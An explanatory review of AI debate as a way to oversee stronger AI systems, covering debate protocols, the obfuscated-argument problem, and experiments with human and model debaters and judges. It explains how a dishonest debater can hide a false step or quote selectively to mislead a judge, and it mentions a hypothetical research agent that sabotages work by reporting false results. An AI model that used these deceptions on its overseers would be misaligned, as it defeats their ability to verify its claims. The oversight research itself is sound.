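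Kovařík and Carey suggest testing whether speaking order affects the result. If the order makes a big difference, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. But a debate can pass this test and still fail to track the truth. In the example with ten sound joints, the judge's estimate is 0.8% whoever speaks first.

### Checking one step of a known procedure

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes debates in which an honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem under debate, and has the advantage even over a liar with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" refers to the limited work required of both the honest debater and the judge.

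In the simplest version, both sides know a procedure that would answer the question in T steps, some of which require a human judgement. The proposer writes down the result of every step. The challenger points to one result it says is wrong, and the judge checks that result against the earlier ones it depends on. If the proposer was honest, there is no wrong step to find. If the proposer's final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, no matter how much computing power the proposer has, and the challenger can find that step by carrying out the procedure itself.

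Brown-Cohen, Irving and their co-authors (2026) calculate that if the procedure is a circuit of about a million simple logical operations, the judge needs to read only 23 bits of the transcript. Twenty of these identify the operation the challenger disputes, and the other three are its two inputs and its output. They also show that if a question depends on all n of its bits, she must read at least about log₂ n bits. These results count only how much she reads, not how long she takes, and a single human judgement might take her a second or a week.

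### When people disagree about a step

Some steps have no single right result because people would judge them differently. Suppose an AI system is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It has to find the relevant studies, leave out those with clear flaws in their methods, and analyse the rest. People may disagree about whether a particular study has a clear flaw, so the 2024 protocol treats the answer as random, as if the system had asked a randomly chosen person.

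Each step of the debate then goes as follows:

1. The proposer states the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes. It might say 75% for "this study has a clear flaw".
2. The two debaters together produce a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is 0.75 or less, the proposer records a yes and leaves the study out. Otherwise it records a no.
4. The challenger either lets the debate continue or challenges the 75%.

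A challenge ends the debate. The judge puts only the challenged question to a sample of people and compares the share who say yes with the proposer's 75%. If the difference reaches a set tolerance, the challenger wins; otherwise, the proposer wins. If the challenger never objects, the last result in the record is the verdict, and the judge doesn't need to ask anyone.

The shared random number stops the proposer from picking the results it likes. Without it, the proposer could correctly state 50% at each of ten steps but always record the more convenient answer. Each entry would look reasonable, although an honest run would produce that record only about once in a thousand times. Irving and colleagues had left this problem open in 2018. In the new protocol, each debater supplies a number without knowing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result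 is random if at least one debater chose its number at random. To keep the numbers independent, each debater gets its rival's number from a separate copy of the rival that can't communicate with the original.

### How much small errors matter

A proposer could still shade every probability slightly. Whether that matters depends on how sensitive the procedure is to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K, using what mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition:

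change in the probability of a final "yes" ≤ K × largest change in any single step's probability

Suppose a procedure picks one of 100 people at random and reports that person's answer. If each person's chance of saying yes changes by one percentage point, the chance that it reports yes changes by at most one point, so K is 1. A second procedure asks all 100 people and reports whether the number who said yes is odd. The chance of an odd number is zero if everyone is certain to say no, but it rises to 43% if each person has a 1% chance of saying yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that there is little point in running such a sensitive procedure, because nobody can measure human opinion accurately enough to make its result meaningful.

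The protocol sets its tolerance using d, which is 150K rounded up:

| Quantity | Formula | Value when K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error that an honest proposer almost always stays below | 1/(8d) | 0.08 points |
| Judge's tolerance | 1/(4d) | 0.17 points |
| Gap at which an honest challenger objects | 1/(2d) | 0.33 points |
| Error that almost always leads to a challenge | 3/(4d) | 0.50 points |
| People the judge samples after a challenge | 192d² × ln 100 | about 20 million |

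If the challenger falsely accuses an accurate proposer, the judge sides with the proposer more than 98% of the time. If the proposer misstates a probability by half a point or more, it has less than a 4% chance of getting away with it. The proposer can make smaller errors at every step without an honest challenger objecting, but the Lipschitz condition limits their combined effect on the final probability to 1 in 150.

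The debate is meant for questions that the procedure itself would answer correctly at least two-thirds of the time. An honest proposer wins at least 60% of debates when the right answer is yes, and an honest challenger wins at least 60% when it is no, whatever the opponent does. A dishonest debater can win up to 40% of the time, mostly because the procedure sometimes gives the wrong answer. If the honest side wins each debate with probability 60%, the majority verdict of 101 debates is right about 98% of the time.

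The judge's work doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, but 20 million people is a very large sample. The exact figure depends on the details of the proof, and a computer-checked version uses different constants. But any method would need a large sample to test such a small tolerance. An ordinary opinion poll would need about 350,000 respondents for a margin of error of 0.17 points. The sample also grows with the square of K, so the judge saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T. With the constants above, even when K is 1, settling a challenge takes fewer human judgements than carrying out the whole procedure only if the procedure has over 20 million steps.

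The protocol also requires an honest debater to predict human opinion to within a small fraction of a percentage point. If it said 75% when the true share was 74%, it would lose to a challenge even if it believed its answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debaters could manage with only approximate knowledge of what people would say.

Even a perfect prediction is only about what people would say. If most people would overlook a flaw in a study, an honest proposer has to report that they would miss it, and the judge's sample will confirm this. The protocol allows for disagreement among people but not for errors they share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some set of questions. Holland and colleagues find that a correct verdict does not determine what else the transcript conveys.

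### Finding the false step and checking it

Where the insurer in the models of hard evidence refuted a claim by showing a document, the challenger in AI debate does so by pointing to a false step in the argument. This works only if the challenger can find that step and the judge can recognize that it is false when she checks it.

The judge can easily check a step that multiplies 7 by 13, but an inference about unfamiliar objects is harder to check. What the challenger has to know depends on the debate. It had to know which part was unsafe in the extension example and the true counts in the prime-counting example. Doubly-efficient debate makes the challenger's search manageable because the procedure has a limited number of steps and the challenger can repeat them all. Its guarantees therefore cover only problems whose full solution a person could check, given enough time to read it all.

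A challenger does not always need to know where the error is. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it. The proposer says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half do, so at least a quarter of the papers the proposer relies on must be unsound or fail to support it. A challenger that picks one of these papers at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a bad one. If the proposer had said that only 50 of 99 papers supported the claim, one bad paper could make it false, and the chance could be as low as one in 50.

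The challenger may then have to attack the paper in the same way, by picking one of the claims it relies on. If this happens five times, with a one in four chance of picking a false claim each time, the challenger has only about a one in 1,000 chance of reaching a false statement that the judge can check. A debater that must defend the false side and isn't penalized for losing would readily take that risk. It would be safer still with an argument whose false step neither debater could find.

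## False arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know that some step is wrong, but neither can tell which. The debater who makes the argument doesn't have to understand it better than the other debater does. Researchers had long known that some debates would be too hard for the debaters, but trials with people showed how easily one side can create such a debate on purpose.

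### The human debate trials

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles in front of a judge who didn't know the subject (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

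Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions and steered away from their weak points. The team therefore divided debates into rounds, each about one part of the argument in the round before. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. "The iceberg's displacement", for instance, could include or exclude the air inside the ice, and they chose whichever meaning suited the part under attack. So the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its rival that doesn't know which part came under attack. With people, a teammate who has seen only the earlier rounds can stand in for the copy.

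Beth Barnes once played both sides of a debate about whether two pipes would squirt water equally far. She was confident that they would if there were no friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

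In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated argument problem and said they had no solution. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They did not measure how often these arguments fooled judges. When a commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

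### How to hide a flaw without knowing where it is

Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. It picks another claim, A, that it thinks has an even chance of being true, and argues both that "A is true" and that "if A is true, so is F". Exactly one of these statements is false. If A is true, it's the second, and if A is false, it's the first. Neither the debater nor its rival knows which.

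Barnes and Christiano show how to choose further claims so that each half splits in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Physics arguments don't divide so neatly, but the method is similar. The debater looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right, has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest expert would say.

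If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, an honest challenger who can't tell which one has to pick a step at random. The challenger finds the false step in one debate out of 1,000 on average, and the liar wins the rest. If the judge repeated the debate 1,000 times, the challenger would have a 63% chance of finding the false step at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 debates, which is more work than reading all 1,000 steps.

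A large enough penalty could in theory deter the liar, but it would have to be more than 999 times the value of winning, by the formula in the earlier section on imperfect exposure. Judges also make mistakes about true steps. If a judge rejected one true step in 100, an honest debater facing the same penalty would lose about nine times the value of a win on average. Judges would have to be very accurate to avoid this. Barnes and Christiano note that, in their honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favour the honest side.

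### Why a true argument can look the same

The judge could distrust any long argument whose steps she can't all check, but she would then reject true arguments as well. When an argument is obfuscated, an honest challenger says there is a mistake somewhere in it but can't say where, and a dishonest challenger can say exactly the same about a true argument.

Checking a few steps hardly helps the judge. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a randomly chosen step will still be sound 999 times in 1,000. If she starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be true or to contain one mistake, she has to check 948 different steps, and find them all sound, before she can be 95% sure that it is true.

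Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number whose two prime factors nobody has identified. The honest debater says that the number isn't prime, because it fails a standard test, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof about the test has a mistake somewhere.

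In this case a judge might still tell the two apart, because mathematicians can check the proof of a test far more easily than they can find the factors. Barnes and Christiano found no similar sign in the physics arguments. Honest physics arguments were also long, with around 30 statements before the debaters had set out even half of the reasoning. The judge also couldn't require an argument to follow the debater's real reasons, since experts often rely on intuitions they can't explain to a beginner.

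They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it. That could be because the argument is short, or because it is robust enough that its conclusion would be false only if many of its steps were. They thought many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by having one debater write out every step, so that the other can repeat them all. This may take too many steps when the AI system has learned shortcuts. Suppose its own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 to explain to a person, so that a full explanation takes a million. If the challenger could point to the faulty shortcut, the debaters would need to write out only that one in full, which would bring the total to 2,000 steps. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on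 the theory, points out that a challenger who can't tell which shortcut is faulty needs all of them written out.

The same post proposes testing whether the first debater can solve the kind of problem it has created. The rival would set it similar problems whose answers the rival already knew. In the RSA example, the rival could multiply two primes of its own and ask whether the smaller one was above or below some number. If the first debater did no better than guessing, the judge would have a reason to distrust its claims about RSA-2048. This test works for only some problems.

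### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a protocol in which the second debater doesn't have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first published it in 2025, and a July 2026 version, with three more co-authors, corrects an error in the main theorem. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong, and whether it is too high or too low.

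Suppose the main claim is that most of nine studies support a drug, and the judge has time to check one study. To keep the example simple, either six of the studies support the drug or three do. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. A random draw turns that probability into a yes or a no. The prover receives 1/9 of a point if the result matches its answer.
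3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and lists nine smaller claims, one for each study.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the nine claims, including how likely they are to be true together. A second draw uses these to mark each study as supporting the drug or not.
5. If the prover said "too low", it receives a third of the gap between the result of this draw (1 if most studies support the drug and 0 if not) and the estimator's first probability. If it said "too high", it loses the same amount. A negative gap reverses the payments.
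6. The prover picks one study and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low or too high. The judge checks the study, and the prover gains or loses the whole gap between the truth and that probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In a longer debate, steps 3 to 5 repeat, and the stakes triple each round.

Suppose the prover claims that six studies support the drug and names them. Only three studies do, all among the six, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each named study a probability of 1/2 of supporting the drug. It also reports that exactly three of the six do not.

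The prover gets nothing from the first draw or the second. The second gives nothing because three supporting studies are not a majority, so the estimator's probabilities are consistent. If the prover then picks one of the six studies and says "too low", it gains half a point if the study is good and loses half a point if it is bad, which averages zero. Saying "too high" is no better. Admitting that the main claim was false would have earned 1/9 of a point, so the prover scores 1/9 of a point less by lying, even though the estimator never identified a bad study.

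A dishonest estimator can't use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose six studies really do support the drug, and the prover knows which. The prover receives:

| What the estimator does | First draw | Second draw | Judge's check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the main claim and the six studies | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Rejects the main claim but accepts the six studies | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
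| Rejects the main claim and doubts the studies enough to justify it | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the last row, the estimator must say that at least two of the six studies are bad. If it spreads its doubt evenly, it gives each study a 2/3 probability of being good. The judge finds that the chosen study is good, and the prover collects the difference. The estimator loses least by accepting the truth. The stakes rise each round so that an honest prover who catches the estimator only in a late round still earns more than it lost earlier.

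### Where good probabilities come from

The estimator needs probabilities that the prover can't exploit, even for claims that neither of them can settle. The proof starts with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If the prover can tell its estimates from the truth by more than a small margin, averaged over many questions, the proof adjusts the estimates to remove the difference. After a limited number of adjustments, the prover can no longer tell the estimates from the truth. The resulting estimator mostly calls the prover's own strategy repeatedly, so it doesn't need to be much more powerful than the prover.

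Nobody can carry out this construction, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The theorem proves that a suitable estimator exists but leaves open whether training would find it. The bound on the estimator's size also grows quickly with q, the number of smaller claims in each round, because it contains the factor 2^(3q). This factor is 64 for two claims and about 134 million for the nine studies.

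### What the prover has to be able to show

An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Let z be the true answers to the smaller claims. Now take any probability distribution over possible answers in which each answer differs from the truth with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable at that point if, for every ε above zero and every such distribution,

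probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

This must hold at every point the debate could reach under the prover's strategy. The paper's original version defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused the error in its theorem. The corrected definition limits the overall probability that each answer is wrong.

The argument from nine studies has a ρ of 3, which is why 3 appeared in the payments. At least two of the six supporting studies must be bad to overturn the conclusion, so if each has a chance ε of being bad, the conclusion fails with probability at most 3ε. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be true, ρ is 1,000, because a one in 1,000 chance of error at each step can make the conclusion certainly false.

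If a true chain of this kind comes up in a debate scored as above, a dishonest estimator can reject the conclusion, give each step a probability of 99.9%, and say that exactly one is false. The honest prover then gains only 1/1,000 of a point, far less than 1/9, while a liar with an obfuscated chain averages zero, so the protocol in effect rejects both. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* treats this as the safe way to fail, because stability affects only whether true arguments win. A good estimator can still keep a dishonest prover from gaining when the argument is unstable.

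The honest prover needs only one stable argument for its answer, even if it knows many unstable ones. A medical conclusion may well have a stable argument if it rests on many independent trials. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one wrong line can ruin them. The paper suggests that debaters could give the mathematical parts as proofs that a computer can check, and debate only the less precise parts.

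### A guarantee about averages

Suppose a debate has d rounds in which the prover divides a claim. Under the stability condition, and if the prover can correctly answer every smaller claim that might come up, an honest prover expects at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points whatever the estimator does. These two conditions may each fail on a small share of questions, γ, in which case this result holds for at least 1 − 2γ of them. The limit on dishonest provers is an average over questions. For every prover strategy there is an estimator of limited size such that

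prover's average payoff ≤ (share of questions it answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

The last term, η, is a small allowance that shrinks as the estimator gets larger. A prover that is right about 80% of questions can therefore earn at most about 80% of what an honest prover is guaranteed. This limit gives the prover a reason to be honest overall, but doesn't let the judge identify the liar in any particular debate.

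The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player moves first. The prover commits to a strategy, anticipating that the estimator will respond as well as it can. The prover has to commit first because the proof builds the estimator out of the prover's strategy. The theorem allows each player to fall slightly short of its best possible payoff.

In every such equilibrium, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if the players fall short by less than ε/ρ^(d+1) and each of the two conditions on its arguments fails on at most that fraction of questions. This limit shrinks by a factor of ρ with each added round. With ρ = 3 and five rounds, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires each condition to fail on at most one question in 72,900.

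### Choosing what to check at random

Li and colleagues give a simpler protocol for the same kind of stable arguments. The proposer answers the question, divides its argument into smaller claims and says which are true. The challenger can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive, meaning its ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the challenger picks one of the claims at random, and the proposer must defend it in the same way. After d rounds, the judge checks the last claim, and the proposer wins if it gave the right answer.

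In the simplest case, described in the previous section, the challenger is equally likely to pick any paper the proposer relies on. In general, it should pick more important claims more often. It gives each claim a weight so that every set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That smallest sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals ρ.

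Suppose a bridge design is safe if one load calculation is correct and most of nine tests were satisfactory. The proposer says that the calculation is correct and that six tests were satisfactory. The challenger gives the calculation a weight of 1, because one mistake there overturns the conclusion, and gives each of the six tests a weight of 1/2, because two of those claims must be false to overturn it. The challenger can work out these weights without knowing which claims are false. The weights add up to 4, so the challenger picks the calculation one time in four and each test one time in eight. If the design is unsafe, the challenger has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim.

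If the proposer's original answer is false, the challenger therefore wins each run of the debate with probability at least

1/ρ^d

This worst-case guarantee holds for every question and every strategy the proposer might use, including obfuscation. An honest proposer wins every run if it can solve all the smaller problems and has an argument within the limit on ρ. The judge can therefore repeat the debate and reject the answer if the proposer ever loses.

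Honesty is also a dominant strategy, so each debater does best by following the protocol honestly whatever the other does. In this protocol, the challenger can use the same method of choosing claims against every prover, whereas in prover-estimator debate it needs a response tailored to the particular prover. Li and colleagues therefore expect training to be more stable.

The number of runs depends on how sensitive the particular argument is:

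| Argument | ρ in each round | Rounds | Statements at the bottom | Runs needed to catch a lie 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim rests on nine others, six of them supporting it | 3 | 5 | 59,049 | about 1,100 |
| A chain of 1,024 steps, repeatedly split in half | 2 | 10 | 1,024 | about 4,700 |

The judge checks one statement per run. For the first argument, she does about 2% of the work of checking everything. For the second, she would do better to read the whole chain, so the new protocol doesn't help with the kind of argument Barnes and Christiano worried about most.

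Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this type can do much better. If every division in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the statements at the bottom are all different, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgements to reach the right verdict with probability 1 − ε. With ε at 1%, that is about 240 judgements for the first argument and 1,000 for the second. The limit applies even to a checker who can see the whole argument and question the proposer freely. If the checker asks for m judgements, there is always some set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion and that the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of finding. With 24 judgements on the first argument, that chance is at most 10%.

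They call their protocol instance-optimal because it comes close to this minimum for every argument, not only the hardest ones. The proof treats human judgement as a black box that can answer questions but that nobody can look inside. Some powerful methods for checking computations require knowing exactly how each step works, and it seems unlikely that anyone could describe human judgement in that much detail. Under the black-box assumption, the result supports what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020, that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw in it.

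The guarantee also assumes that the judge is always right about the last statement. If she wrongly rejected one true statement in 1,000, an honest proposer would have about a two-in-three chance of losing at least one of 1,100 runs. If she allowed a few losses, she would need many more runs to tell an honest proposer, who loses 0.1% of them, from a liar who might lose only about 0.5%.

### Whether debaters can learn to be right

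Both protocols assume an honest debater that can already answer every smaller claim correctly. Lechner and colleagues object that debate is meant to train AI systems, so its theory should explain how debaters learn the answers. A proof that the honest side can always win doesn't show that anyone can find the winning strategy. They also doubt that AI systems will surpass people mainly by doing harder computations. AlphaFold, for example, can predict protein shapes probably because it has learned what real proteins are like, not because it can solve the hardest conceivable versions of the problem.

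The debaters can learn how the judge decides only from her verdicts. The first difficulty is how to score the responder. Suppose the judge faces the same yes-or-no question every day, and the proposer can use one of two arguments. One is decisive and always leads the judge to the right answer, but if the proposer uses the other, she gives whichever answer the responder tells her to. Neither debater knows the right answer or which argument is decisive.

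The proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only when it loses. One time in four, it starts with the wrong answer and the argument that isn't decisive. A responder that contests every answer will defeat it, and the proposer will make at most 1.5 mistakes on average before it finds the right combination. But a responder that always agrees will let it win with the wrong answer every day.

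A responder that only wants to limit its worst-case losses can do no better than always agreeing, because in the worst case the proposer always has a decisive argument and no reply can win. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the debates that the responder could have won, which gives it a reason to contest the answer. They prove that if both debaters do well by this measure, the number of wrong answers is small. However, in another of their examples, opposed debaters who use the best strategies by this measure can still be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

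The best possible performance of cooperating debaters can be calculated exactly. The debate learning dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force by choosing the questions and the verdicts, provided that at least one of the possible judging rules fits everything so far. The best strategy without random choices never makes more mistakes than that. The debaters don't see the correct answers, so they must track how many mistakes they would have made under each rule that is still possible.

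Wrong verdicts make learning harder even for debaters who cooperate. In one example, the right answer is either always yes or always no, but each question has one exchange of arguments that leads the judge to the wrong verdict. If she always applies her rule correctly, the debaters can expect fewer than nine mistakes however long they continue. If she misapplies it k times on average, they can be forced to make at least 1.5k mistakes. For any set of possible rules with dimension d, cooperating debaters can keep their expected mistakes to at most 16kd.

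These results don't contradict the guarantees for prover-estimator debate or the later protocol, because those guarantees concern debaters who already know enough to argue honestly. The examples use questions and judging rules designed to be difficult, so they don't show how often real training would fail. They do undermine the assumption that opposed debaters always learn best. It is unclear, though, how to train debaters to cooperate as the theory requires. Their shared goal is to make as few mistakes as possible, but a judge who doesn't know the correct answers can't count their mistakes, and so can't reward them for making fewer.

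## Experiments with AI and human debaters

Theorems about debate describe an equilibrium, but training an AI system may not produce one. The system adjusts to the debates it plays, and it may stop improving early or never try the arguments that would win. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute set out what a developer would have to show to apply the theorems to a trained system, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

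Their imagined system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The company trains it on debates and must then defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small once the system is in use, because the company keeps training it on debates about its work.
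4. The setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

To support the last claim, Buhl and colleagues would run the agent in a data centre with no outside connection and reset it after each task, so that a few bad answers could do only limited damage. They don't think anyone can yet make the whole argument convincingly.

The theorems in the last two sections concern the second claim, and most of them assume a judge who is right about whatever she checks. Experiments can test how well real judges do. Many experiments leave the debaters untrained and test only whether a judge decides better after hearing a debate.

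### Debates about a text the judge can't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest experimental match to a dispute over partly verifiable claims. Each debate is about a science fiction story around 28,000 characters long. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only a question about it, two possible answers and whatever the debaters write. One answer is right, and each debater has to defend an answer assigned at random.

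Debaters can claim anything about the story, so most of what they write is cheap talk. They can also quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software highlights the quotations so the judge knows they are word for word. A highlighted quotation is hard evidence, because a debater can't produce one unless the words are in the story.

The questions come from a collection called QuALITY. The researchers chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader with unlimited time got right. General knowledge didn't help the judges, who began 91% of debates between 45% and 55% confident in each answer.

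For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser instead, an arrangement called consultancy. The adviser defended the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the other half, and could write and quote twice as much as a debater. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debating team. In some sessions, the AI model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or adviser.

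*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with newer AI debaters and both human and AI judges. For each argument, a debater produced 16 drafts and another model picked the most persuasive. The first two columns below are from the 2023 study and the last two from the 2024 study.

| Correct verdicts | People argue, people judge | GPT-4 argues, people judge | GPT-4-Turbo argues, people judge | GPT-4-Turbo argues, AI judges |
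|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50% by chance | 50% by chance | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 74% | 80% | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 84% | 78% | 88% | 76% |
| Estimate for a judge with the full text | 92.5% | 92.5% | at least 89% | 92.5% |

These results were better than those of experiments published in 2022, in which debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions from the same collection.

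Debate beat the single adviser in every column except the second, where the difference is too small to mean much. GPT-4 was a weak debater. It quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It also rarely misled judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer misled the judge in 40% of sessions.

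The AI judges did badly with a single adviser because they were gullible. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in this earlier work believed the adviser about 90% of the time. A judge that did so whether or not the adviser was truthful would be right in 90% of sessions with a truthful adviser and 10% of sessions with an untruthful one, or half overall.

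Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were. More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made it less accurate. In debates, the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. This gives some support to the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when a quotation can settle the matter. Khan and colleagues limit their findings to debates with verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent its own version of the story, and a judge who hadn't read the original could not tell.

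### What a quotation check misses

Checking quotations stops debaters from forging them, but not from leaving out the sentence that matters. A story of 28,000 characters contains about 110 passages of 250 characters, and a dishonest debater needs only a few that seem to support the wrong answer.

Suppose the captain in a story swears on page 2 that he will never go home, and changes his mind on page 20. An adviser defending "he never goes home" can quote page 2. The quotation is genuine, and the software highlights it. To find the truth, the judge would have to suspect that a later passage existed and ask for it. In a debate, the rival has also read page 20 and can quote it.

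Michael and colleagues examined what had caused the wrong verdicts. In 52% of the wrong verdicts that followed a session with a human adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. In 46% of the wrong verdicts that followed a debate, the debater with the right answer had not used important evidence from the story. These percentages are rough because there were only about 25 wrong verdicts of each kind. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with AI debaters, whose most common failing when defending the right answer was choosing poor quotations.

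The presence of a rival also makes claims more credible, even when nobody quotes the story. Human advisers quoted more per round than human debaters, yet their sessions took longer, averaging four rounds compared with 2.7. By the end, judges had seen 5.8% of the story from advisers and 3.5% from debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that an adviser has to back up everything because the judge has no other reason to believe it, whereas a debater's claim gains some credibility simply because the rival has failed to refute it. The unexposed claims in the contractor example gained credibility in the same way.

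Debate works only if the judge gives the debaters time to answer each other. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts after debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could respond to the other. In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument from the debater with the right answer.

The judges also had to say how sure they were. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who said "50%" at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 with a human adviser. By this measure, talking to the adviser was worse than not bothering, although it led to the right answer 74% of the time, because judges who were wrong were often confident.

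### What assigned sides leave out

In all these debates, the rules made one debater argue for a falsehood. A result of 84% therefore means that judges usually rejected the falsehood. It doesn't measure how honest debaters would be if they had a choice. Michael and colleagues also report at least one case in which a debater with the right answer deliberately said something false because it seemed the best way to win.

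Nobody had told the judges to punish lies, but they usually ruled firmly against a debater they had caught in an obvious one. As discussed earlier, this does little to deter a debater who would also lose by telling the truth.

Assigned sides may also exaggerate debate's advantage over a single adviser, because the adviser in these experiments is as likely to be wrong as right. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training, in which people rate an AI system's answers and may reward ones that only sound right. They point out that a system trained this way might be right more than half the time. If an adviser who could choose its answer was right 90% of the time, a judge who always believed it would be right just as often, which is better than any debate result in the table.

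*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) first measured what each model believed, then asked which side it preferred to defend. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The questions were subjective, so the experiment can't show whether true claims have an advantage in debate. If a model believed something false, the same effect would make it more persuasive when it defended that false claim.

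### When the judge can see the whole problem

A judge who hasn't read a story lacks information that a quotation can supply. Supervisors of advanced AI systems may instead have all the information and still be unable to make sense of it. Zachary Kenton and co-authors tested this in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker AI models to judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes debate's gains over consultancy in these tests as smaller than in the hidden-passage experiments. When the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

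Even on the story questions, debate helps less when the judge can read the passage. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of debate's benefit came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge reason about it.

In one experiment, the judge saw the full problem and both debaters could argue for the side they believed. One AI model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic then said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic, so no model had to argue for an answer it thought was wrong.

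The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approved everything would score badly.

| Task | Debater, and problems it solves alone | Judge, and problems it solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 points |
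| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Visual puzzles | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 points |

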